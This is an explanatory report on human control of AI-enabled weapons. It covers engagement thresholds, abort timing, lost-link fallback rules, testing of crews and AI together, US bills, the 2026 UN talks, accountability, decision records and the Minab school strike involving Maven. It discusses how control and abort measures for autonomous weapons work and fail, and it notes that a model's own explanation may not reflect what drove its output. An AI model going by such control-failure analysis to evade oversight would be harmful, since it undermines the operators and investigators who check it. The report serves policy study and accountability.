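For a gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles, M is the loss of the crew's lives. If nothing else in the area flies like a missile, F is some wasted ammunition, so firing makes sense even when p is low. For a drone that hunts supply trucks, M is usually one truck that gets away, and F may be the deaths of a family in a car. If F is 50 times M, p must exceed 98%. In the earlier example, 19% of alerts were real with clear sensors and under 7% with degraded ones, both well below that threshold. Meeting the threshold does not make an unlawful attack lawful, but the formula shows why a firing default is easier to defend for a ship's gun than for a hunting drone.

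The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, if the weapons fire only at objects, not people. Human Rights Watch, which criticises the policy on many other points, accepts that such an exemption may be legitimate.

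Defensive decisions can also be hard. Near an air route, F can be the loss of an airliner full of passengers, as it was for the Vincennes, or of a friendly aircrew, as it was for the Patriot units in Iraq. If shooting down an airliner and missing a missile are equally bad, p has to exceed 50% to justify firing. Holding fire on an artillery gun can also do serious harm, because a gun that escapes can kill soldiers the next day.

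A commander can set different defaults for different targets. A ship's defensive system could wait for approval before firing at most targets, but fire unless a person stops it when an object is flying faster than any airliner and heading straight for the ship. The commander would decide on this rule beforehand, and testers could check whether the radar measures speed and direction well enough under jamming to apply it.

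### Abort, lost links and fallback

An abort command is useful only if it reaches the weapon while the weapon can still turn away. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it, might close at 50 metres a second. If the video takes one second to reach the operator, the operator takes three seconds to react, the command takes one second to arrive and the munition takes four to steer to an empty field, the camera must show a mistake at least nine seconds, or 450 metres, before impact. If it cannot show that a targeted truck is an ambulance until 300 metres, the abort command will come too late. Flying at half the speed would reduce the required distance to 225 metres and make the abort useful again. Jamming that adds two seconds in each direction would increase it to 650 metres at full speed.

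Under the UN draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A state could therefore comply with a timer alone, leaving nobody able to abort. A timer is a useful backstop because it works without a communications link, but it cannot respond if a bus drives up to the target. Aborting also requires somewhere safe for the weapon to go, which is harder to find over a city than at sea.

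When the link fails altogether, the weapon has to follow a rule chosen in advance. It can continue towards a target the operator has already selected, circle and wait, fly home, land, destroy itself, or look for new targets. Just Security reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. It also describes a disputed case in Libya where, according to a 2021 UN report, Turkish Kargu-2 drones were used without a data link against convoys and retreating fighters. This led some analysts to call the drones fully autonomous, a description the manufacturer rejects.

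Each of these rules has a weakness. A drone that flies home can show the enemy where its operators are, and one that lands may let the enemy capture its software. A drone that waits uses up its battery. A drone that continues towards its selected target still follows the human decision, but it may lose the target behind a building and start tracking another vehicle on the far side.

Some systems can also fall back to a simpler mode, for example from recognition software to fixed coordinates, or from automatic to manual fire, but the simpler mode is not always safer. A missile that reverts to fixed coordinates will strike them even if the target has left, and a crew that suddenly has to aim by hand may be out of practice. An enemy may deliberately cause the fallback because the simpler mode is easier to beat. Crews can also lose track of which mode they are in. Testers therefore have to cover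 the switches between modes as well as the modes themselves, and a system with five modes has up to 20 possible switches. The Department of Defense requires extra tests of each new or revised operating state, and changes to the switches between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

### Testing the crew and the weapon together

Small changes in how tasks are divided between humans and AI can change the result even when the software stays the same. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated an unmanned ground vehicle that had to cross a road network with hidden explosives. A drone scanned the road ahead, a human or an AI system judged whether it was clear, and a human or an AI system chose the route. The AI was faster than the human, but its accuracy varied more between types of terrain.

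The researchers ran this task under many arrangements. In one, a human had to approve the AI's judgement of each road. In another, which they call command by veto, the human could overrule the AI's route but did not have to act. They varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of explosives, and the confidence of the human and the AI. They measured travel time, classification errors and explosives hit.

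The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. The combined systems did not simply score between people alone and AI alone. For some arrangements, enlarging the map while keeping the same density of explosives changed their relative performance a lot. An army could therefore find that a veto works better than approval on a small test range, then see the order reverse in a larger area.

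The study also simulated the humans in software. In one model, the confidence required of the AI falls after each correct decision and rises by 20% after the vehicle hits an explosive. This rule is plausible, but real soldiers may not follow it, and crossing a minefield is different from deciding whether to fire. The study is good evidence that testers should compare several arrangements, but it is only a weak guide to which one to choose.

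A test with real people should use crews from ordinary units, not the contractor's engineers, and should last a full shift with the usual radio traffic and paperwork. Testers should stage situations that challenge each control in turn, such as a harmless object labelled as a threat, a target just outside the permitted area, a civilian who arrives after approval, and a threat that the software does not report. They should also degrade the communications link in several ways, because each creates a different problem for the operator, who may be able to see but not send commands, or may be able to send commands while seeing a frozen picture.

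The results should show where control breaks down. The table gives invented figures for a weapon that fires unless stopped.

| | Normal link | Degraded link |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 100 | 100 |
| Operator notices | 80 | 75 |
| Operator sends the stop command in time | 70 | 40 |
| Weapon receives it in time | 69 | 20 |
| Weapon stops safely | 66 | 18 |

The degraded link cuts the number of successful stops from 66 to 18. Reporting only how many errors operators noticed would make the link seem to matter little, because the biggest loss comes from operators who notice the error but react too late. An earlier warning or a quicker control might therefore help more than a sharper picture.

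As with reviews of recommendations, testers also have to count the sound engagements that operators stop. They should report the spread of reaction times as well as the average. If half the interventions take three seconds and half take nine, the average of six is within an eight-second limit, but half the interventions come too late. The formula for trials without a failure applies again to the abort itself. To show with 95% confidence that at most one abort in 20 fails, testers need 59 successful aborts in a row for each kind of link that the test covers.

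### What the HALO Act would require

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*, would turn much of the Pentagon's directive into law and tighten parts of it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697 on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Its design rules cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets.

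Such a weapon would have to complete its engagements within a set time, a set area and a set group of potential targets, and could not widen those limits without explicit human authorisation. If it could not stay within them, it would have to stop until an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. The directive is looser because it lets a weapon request more input from its operator and then continue. The stricter rule works much better for a drone over a town, where stopping usually does little harm, than for a ship's gun, where stopping for an evaluation ten seconds before impact would leave the ship without a defence.

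The bill also requires a "designated commander" to review any attack on previously unauthorised targets. It defines that person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer could be far from the fighting and responsible for hundreds of weapons. The rule would work best if the officer used that authority before the mission, when setting the limits.

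Section 3(f) deals with lost communications. If the link to an unmanned platform fails or degrades, the weapon must not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The 2012 version of the directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the 2023 version has none. Jamming would test the new rule in at least five situations:

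| When the link fails | Under section 3(f) |
|---|---|
| A drone is homing in on a tank that its operator selected | It may continue |
| A drone is searching and has no selected target | It may not attack |
| A drone arrives to find that the selected formation has scattered | Unclear |
| An operator has told a drone to attack any tank in an area | Unclear |
| A missile approaches an uncrewed boat that has a defensive gun | The gun may not fire |

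The second situation shows the rule's military disadvantage. If 100 drones are searching and jamming cuts off 80 before their operators select targets, only 20 can attack. The rule therefore rewards the enemy for jamming, but it also prevents 80 drones from hunting for targets unsupervised. That tradeoff seems worthwhile near civilians.

It is unclear whether a scattered formation still counts as a "specific target group" because the bill copies the directive's definition, which leaves unclear when a group stops being one. The bill's other rules help a little, because searching for single tanks over a much wider area would materially expand the geographic scope. That expansion requires the commander's review, which a drone without a link cannot get.

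The fourth situation exposes what may be a drafting mistake. Section 3(f) applies to individual targets, specific groups, and "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected. Its drafters probably added classes to make the rule stricter. But the wording can imply that an operator may select a whole class, such as tanks, and that a jammed drone may then attack any member of it. On a stricter reading, each tank is an individual target that nobody selected, so the drone must not attack. The UN experts faced a similar problem. According to a United Nations transcript of their session on 4 September 2026, the chair recorded that a specific group means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, not a category within which the weapon chooses. Adding a similar sentence to the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

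The gap affecting the uncrewed boat is probably an oversight. Section 4 exempts from advance review supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, but the exemption does not extend to section 3(f). Once jamming cuts the link, the gun could not fire at a newly arrived missile. This is tolerable because nobody is on board, though an exception for fast missiles far from civilian traffic would reduce safety only slightly.

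Testers would also need to know what counts as "degraded", which is not in the bill's list of definitions. Radio links in a war zone are rarely perfect, so a requirement might set a threshold, such as a delay of more than two seconds or a loss of video for five seconds. Spoofing is harder to handle, because convincing false commands would not trigger the weapon's lost-link rule. The bill relies on a separate requirement that the AI resist spoofing.

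The bill is weakest on whether operators have enough time to decide. It requires tests against adaptive opponents with realistic civilian activity, but provides only that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations. Before fielding, senior officials would have to verify that a commander can control the weapon, which is hard to do without measuring how quickly people respond. But the bill exempts most supervised defensive weapons, whose operators have the least time, from that review unless the weapon's engagement zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Changing "may" to "shall" in the testing provision would do more for human control under time pressure than most of the bill's other provisions.

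### Two standards of human control

These drafting questions reflect a dispute over what people must be able to do. At UN talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". At the same session, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

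Supporters of meaningful human control, such as Human Rights Watch, want to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which excludes a bridge or a lorry that becomes a target only through its use. The British campaign group Article 36, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), would also count a weapon as autonomous if a person gives it only nominal input after activation.

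| Weapon | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at missiles | Allowed with rules, if the crew can really intervene | Allowed without senior review |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a small area for ten minutes without a link | Depends on whether advance limits count as control | Allowed after senior review |
| Drone that selects and attacks people by itself | Banned | Allowed after senior review |
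| Drone whose operator approves each target after two seconds | Banned if the approval is only nominal | Allowed without senior review |

The American argument is that the law of war already requires human judgement in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions; that a fixed standard could hold back forces whose opponents ignore it; and that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons stay responsible whatever the technology. The Lieber Institute article adds that a rigid control requirement could force operators to steer everything by hand, which would be too slow against fast threats.

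That last objection is weaker than it looks, because people can control a weapon without steering it. The UN draft lists limits on area, duration and targets among the ways to ensure human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the talks asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. If they can, the two standards are similar for ships' guns and perhaps for the tank-hunting drone, but still very different for weapons that target people.

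Both phrases are also vague. Just Security notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that theirs was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the situation. This is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from missile defence to drones over a city. But Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides, and that officials can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to flexibility but concludes that the standard could become a formality without minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. "Meaningful" is no more precise by itself. Testers could not pass or fail a weapon on either word, but they could on a requirement that operators stop 90% of planted errors within eight seconds over a degraded link.

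### The 2026 UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and landmines. Its expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a United Nations preparatory meeting held the following week.

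States agreed on these words partly because they read them differently. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred an earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

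The chair recorded agreement that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed for. A drone that can carry out a whole mission alone would therefore probably count as autonomous even if its operators approve each attack, whereas American practice treats such a drone as semi-autonomous.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked the mandate by opposing it, since the convention decides by consensus. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.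 Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The new mandate goes further than the last one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But a single state can still block a binding protocol when the drafting ends. Until then, national rules such as Directive 3000.09 will determine how much control an operator must have and what a weapon does when its link fails.

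## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision, and what records that requires

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so existing law and military discipline determine who must answer when an AI-assisted attack kills the wrong people. The commander, the state and the supplier may each be accountable, and someone has to investigate and repair the harm. Each kind of accountability requires different proof, so a state can be liable for an attack even if no officer is guilty of a crime.

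### Four kinds of accountability

Commanders are personally responsible for unlawful attacks they order and can be imprisoned for them. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the same applies to crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, considers this strict requirement appropriate, but notes that it leaves nobody criminally liable for an accident in which nobody acted wilfully.

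Courts differ on whether "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it does, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who ignored a warning that a target record was old could be guilty under the first standard but not the second. Under either standard, a prosecutor would need proof that the officer saw the warning.

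Under the 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not a guilty individual can be found. It cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software or by showing that several offices each made a small mistake. But the state must still have broken the law, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. According to an article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, a mistake in choosing a target is no excuse if the military failed to keep its "no strike" lists up to date. If the military did take every feasible precaution, an honest mistake is not a breach, and Crootof points out that the victims then have no legal remedy.

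Developers and suppliers mostly owe their duties to the government that buys from them. Crootof writes that American military contractors are indemnified from product liability. Foreign victims also have little chance in American courts. In 1992, a US appeals court rejected claims by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and companies that built the Aegis system. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, also protects contractors if they followed reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and warned the government of the dangers they knew about. That gives suppliers a reason to put warnings in writing. The rule is harder to apply to trained models, which may have no precise specification, as with Maven in its early years.

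The duty to investigate and repair can remain even when nobody is at fault. Repair includes correcting the database or software and compensating families. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. Crootof proposes permanent arrangements to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, partly because paying for accidents would give armed forces a reason to prevent them.

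### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on learning machines, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
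2. People can fairly take the blame for a result only if they could control or foresee it.
3. Neither the designers nor the commander can fully control or foresee what a weapon will do if it learns and chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon cannot take the blame either, because punishment means nothing to a machine.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly take the blame for its killings, and armies should not use it.

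The usual argument for holding commanders responsible is that they already answer for unpredictable means of war. Artillery shells scatter and soldiers disobey orders, yet the officer who chose to use them remains responsible. Command responsibility in the strict sense does not quite fit, because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, which a machine cannot do. The stronger version of the argument relies on the commander's own duty to take precautions. An officer who sends an unreliable weapon into a town has broken that duty, whatever the weapon does.

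Sparrow rejected the comparison with artillery for highly autonomous weapons. A shell lands near where a person aimed it, but a machine that chooses its own targets makes a further decision. Sparrow argued that the more of that decision the machine makes, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

The dispute is therefore about the second premise, and about whether a person must foresee the particular death or only the risk of such deaths. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and a commander sends a group of drones past 5,000 civilian vehicles. The commander can expect the drones to attack about five of them by mistake, but can't know which. If the commander uses the drones in conditions that testers haven't tried, nobody has such a figure, but the commander still chooses to launch without one. Responsibility for the risk seems enough to justify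 blame in both cases. Courts already accept this for drivers who speed past a school without knowing which child they might hit.

A small gap in responsibility remains, because an enemy may invent a trick that no reasonable tester would have anticipated, and a careful commander may then kill civilians without being at fault. A hidden defect in an ordinary bomb can have the same result. Compensation suits such cases better than punishment.

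Decision support software creates a different problem, one of organisation more than autonomy. An analyst may fail to update a record, an engineer may leave out a warning, a planner may accept the software's ranking and a commander may approve the strike. Each contributed to the mistake, and each can reasonably say someone else should have caught it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Investigators can work out each person's part only if they know what information each had at the time.

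### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. A reviewer, usually a military lawyer, checks whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it causes needless suffering. The reviewer must also decide whether troops can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a weapon that uses AI, this is the hardest part of the review.

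To decide this for a drone that searches for and attacks armoured vehicles, a lawyer needs the declared operating conditions, how often the drone selects civilian objects in each condition, and test results under jamming and deception, not just a design document. If operators are supposed to stop mistakes, the lawyer also needs results from trials with typical crews.

Suppose testers show the drone 500 civilian trucks and it selects none. By the formula for trials without a failure, this rules out an error rate above about 0.6%. If the rate were that high, a mission that passed 20 civilian trucks would produce 0.12 wrong selections on average, and one that passed 1,000 along a busy road would produce six. The law of war sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer still has to make a legal judgement, but these figures could justify approving the drone for open country and forbidding its use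 on main roads.

It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision support. A ranked list of targets does not injure anyone by itself, but software that helps an army attack 1,000 targets in a day arguably changes its method of warfare. If lawyers review only munitions, they may approve an accurate missile without examining the software and database that determine its target.

Software can also change after its legal review. Suppose a review takes three months and the developers release a new version every month. When the lawyer signs, the approved version is already three releases old. The simplest solution is to freeze the software between reviews, but this also delays repairs, including defences against new enemy tricks. When updates are frequent, a better solution is for the lawyer to approve a set of tests and pass marks in advance. A new version that passes can enter service, while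 a new type of target, a new region or a lower pass mark requires another review. A weapon that changes its own target recognition during a mission cannot meet this condition, because nobody has tested the version that attacks.

If engineers connect a targeting program to another database, its recommendations can change even though its version number stays the same. The approval should therefore list the program's data sources too.

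### What a decision record has to contain

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the software did and what people could have known. A useful record contains at least the following:

| What to record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and date | Whether information was old, missing or contradictory |
| Software and model version, settings and data sources | Whether this was the version that testers and lawyers approved |
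| The output, its rank and confidence, and the alternatives | Whether the software erred, and how confident it was |
| The screen the operator saw, including warnings | Whether the operator had a fair chance to notice a problem |
| Time spent, and which evidence the operator opened | Whether there was a real review |
| The decision, the reasons, and who made it | Who approved the attack or dismissed a warning |
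| The outcome, from a source other than the same software | Whether the decision was right |

With the inputs and the exact version of the software, investigators can also rerun it with one entry corrected, such as a building's use, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation disappears, the wrong entry probably caused it; otherwise, there is another fault to find. For a language model, they would also need the full prompt, including any attached documents, and would have to repeat the run many times because the answers vary. The model's own explanation is not a substitute, because it may not describe what produced the answer.

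The record has to include the recommendations that people rejected. Otherwise nobody can tell whether reviewers who approved 95% of the software's recommendations caught most of its errors or almost none. Recorded review times can be misleading, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and will have a reason to do so if superiors check the times. A list of the images and documents the officer opened is harder to fake.

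A headquarters can store a record of every recommendation without serious difficulty. If each record takes 10 megabytes, 5,000 recommendations a day take 50 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Keeping records from a drone is harder, because it may destroy itself in the attack and jamming may stop it from sending data first. The launching unit can at least keep the software version, the mission limits and the last data received from the drone. An office outside the unit should hold a copy of all these records that the unit cannot edit.

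Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the check after an attack matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without it, he told Newsweek, a military cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). An earlier American case shows how hard this can be to establish. After air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning from Project Maven had helped to identify targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to the monitoring group Airwars, but that admission alone doesn't show whether the software chose the target of the strike that caused it.

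### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) put the toll at at least 175.

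The United States has still not published its findings on the Iranian school strike. In March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American missile, and the military opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but officials wanted to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

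In its published conclusions, the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. This does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school, because a planner can hit the intended building and still be wrong about its use.

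The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. Rona (2026), a less partisan critic, writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Recklessness is the hardest part for outsiders to prove, because it depends on what particular officers knew.

#### The data behind the strike

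The evidence that the data was outdated is strong, though it comes mostly from unnamed officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground for years.

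An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The database's automated replacement is years late. The Los Angeles Times reported these details, which The Decoder summarised in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

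Press accounts differ on what commanders could have known. The Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst's note never reached them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Other reports claim that commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old. Both can be true, because officers could see a general warning about a record's age without learning that the building is now a school. Such a warning is still a reason to order a new image. If officers saw one, the case for recklessness is much stronger than if they saw only a record that looked normal.

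#### What part AI had

Senior officials confirmed that the campaign relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It is less certain whether Maven contributed to this strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command declined to comment on this. Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials cited in a Just Security legal analysis said an error by an AI targeting system was unlikely.

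Bloomberg's September investigation describes a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. They said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

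These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Maven apparently worked as designed but used a false record, so "AI error" is a poor description. But a program that turns old records into a list of recommended targets can make those records look freshly checked. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The source is a partisan newsletter that also relays Bloomberg's reporting. If the claim is true, staff relied on a safeguard that the software did not have. That is an error of omission of a kind the West Point experiment could not measure.

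The part language models played is even less clear. Claude was built into Maven, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that such a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the error did not have the embassy's new address. Within a year the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. A mistake like the one at Minab could therefore happen without Maven, but Maven may have made one more likely by leaving less time for someone to look for a newer picture.

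#### Which records would settle it

| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven propose the site, or only display a target that a person had already chosen? | Maven's outputs and inputs, with times |
| Did anyone see and dismiss a warning about old data? | Saved screens and a log of dismissed warnings |
| Did anyone carry out the optional check of the underlying intelligence, or ask for a new image comparison? | Requests and replies from the vetting and imagery offices |
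| How closely did reviewers look at this site? | Times, and the list of images they opened |
| Did a language model summarise or rank information about it? | Model version, prompts and replies |
| Who approved the strike, and why? | The approval, with names and reasons |

Rerunning Maven with the building marked as a school would show whether the software excludes schools reliably. An equally useful test would keep the wrong label, add a clear warning about its age, and check whether planners ask for a new image.

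An individual's guilt may depend on whether that person dismissed a warning, but the United States can be liable either way for the combined failure of the analyst, the database staff and the commanders to check, because they all worked for it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. That may be right under its contract. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

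Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes are sensible if the new checks use different sources. Without published findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the changes address the actual causes, and the families have no official explanation. Human Rights Watch wants the United States to publish the findings, discipline or prosecute those responsible, and carry out reforms.

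### What Congress would require

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates; supervise, intervene in or end its use of force; and ensure that it complies with the law.

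Despite its name, the definition describes what people must be able to do but does not specify who answers for a failure. The HALO Act at least identifies a designated commander. Kelly's bill also weakens the duty to allow supervision and intervention with the phrase "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a weapon with no communications link and argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate.

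The bill's rule on records is more useful. The Pentagon would have to keep target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an engagement. The rule covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to Maven, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". A neural network has no decision logic that a person can simply read, so the practical equivalent is to save the exact version of the network and its inputs for a rerun. The bill does not explicitly require records of the data's age, the operator's screen, the time spent or the outcome. Minab shows why it should require each of these.

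S. 4682 would also create a central repository for incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would cover malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, failures in how people and machines work together, and cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Near misses are worth recording because they are probably more common than deaths and easier to discuss openly.

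Minab should count as an incident, since rules of engagement would not permit knowingly attacking a school. But an official might argue that the software worked correctly and the error was in the database. Adding "outdated or incorrect input data" to the list would prevent that argument. Public trackers currently have to rely on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page, for example, describes the software as "reportedly" implicated at Minab.

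A repository needs a rule about when its reports can be used to assign blame. Officers might not report their own near misses if prosecutors can use the reports, yet families have a strong claim to accountability when someone dies. American aviation keeps near-miss reports confidential but does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. S. 4682 would protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns about reliability or the design of controls, but it does not say whether this covers reports of their own mistakes. Congress would receive classified briefings twice a year, so the public might learn little.

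Parts of the bill are more likely to become law through the annual defence bill. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal 2027 that includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", the duty to keep records and an incident repository, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but it also includes substantial parts of Kelly's.

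In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam worked with Kelly on the proposal that includes incident reporting. The House committee's own defence bill, approved on 5 June, would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but it is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer, neither version had become law, and it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December.

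### Who may limit a model's use

Suppliers can also try to prevent misuse through their contracts, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Crootof sees the refusal as a supplier's warning that its product is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the designation as punishment. In August a California court ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court accepted, by two votes to one, the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was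 a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier often knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but voters cannot remove its executives, and a commander cannot answer for a model that a company might change or withdraw during a war. Crootof criticizes the Pentagon but also thinks that private companies should not have to guard against misuse. A better arrangement would require suppliers to state known limits in writing and the Pentagon to respond to them in its legal review, so that investigators could later see who had known about a weakness and accepted it.

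## Approval, independent testing and monitoring after a system is fielded

A supplier's written warning is useful only if someone who can reject the system reads it. In the United States, senior officials approve some autonomous weapons, testers judge whether they work, and the service that owns a weapon must monitor it afterwards and retest it when it changes. The rules cover approval in fair detail but give much less guidance on when to take a system out of service.

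### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

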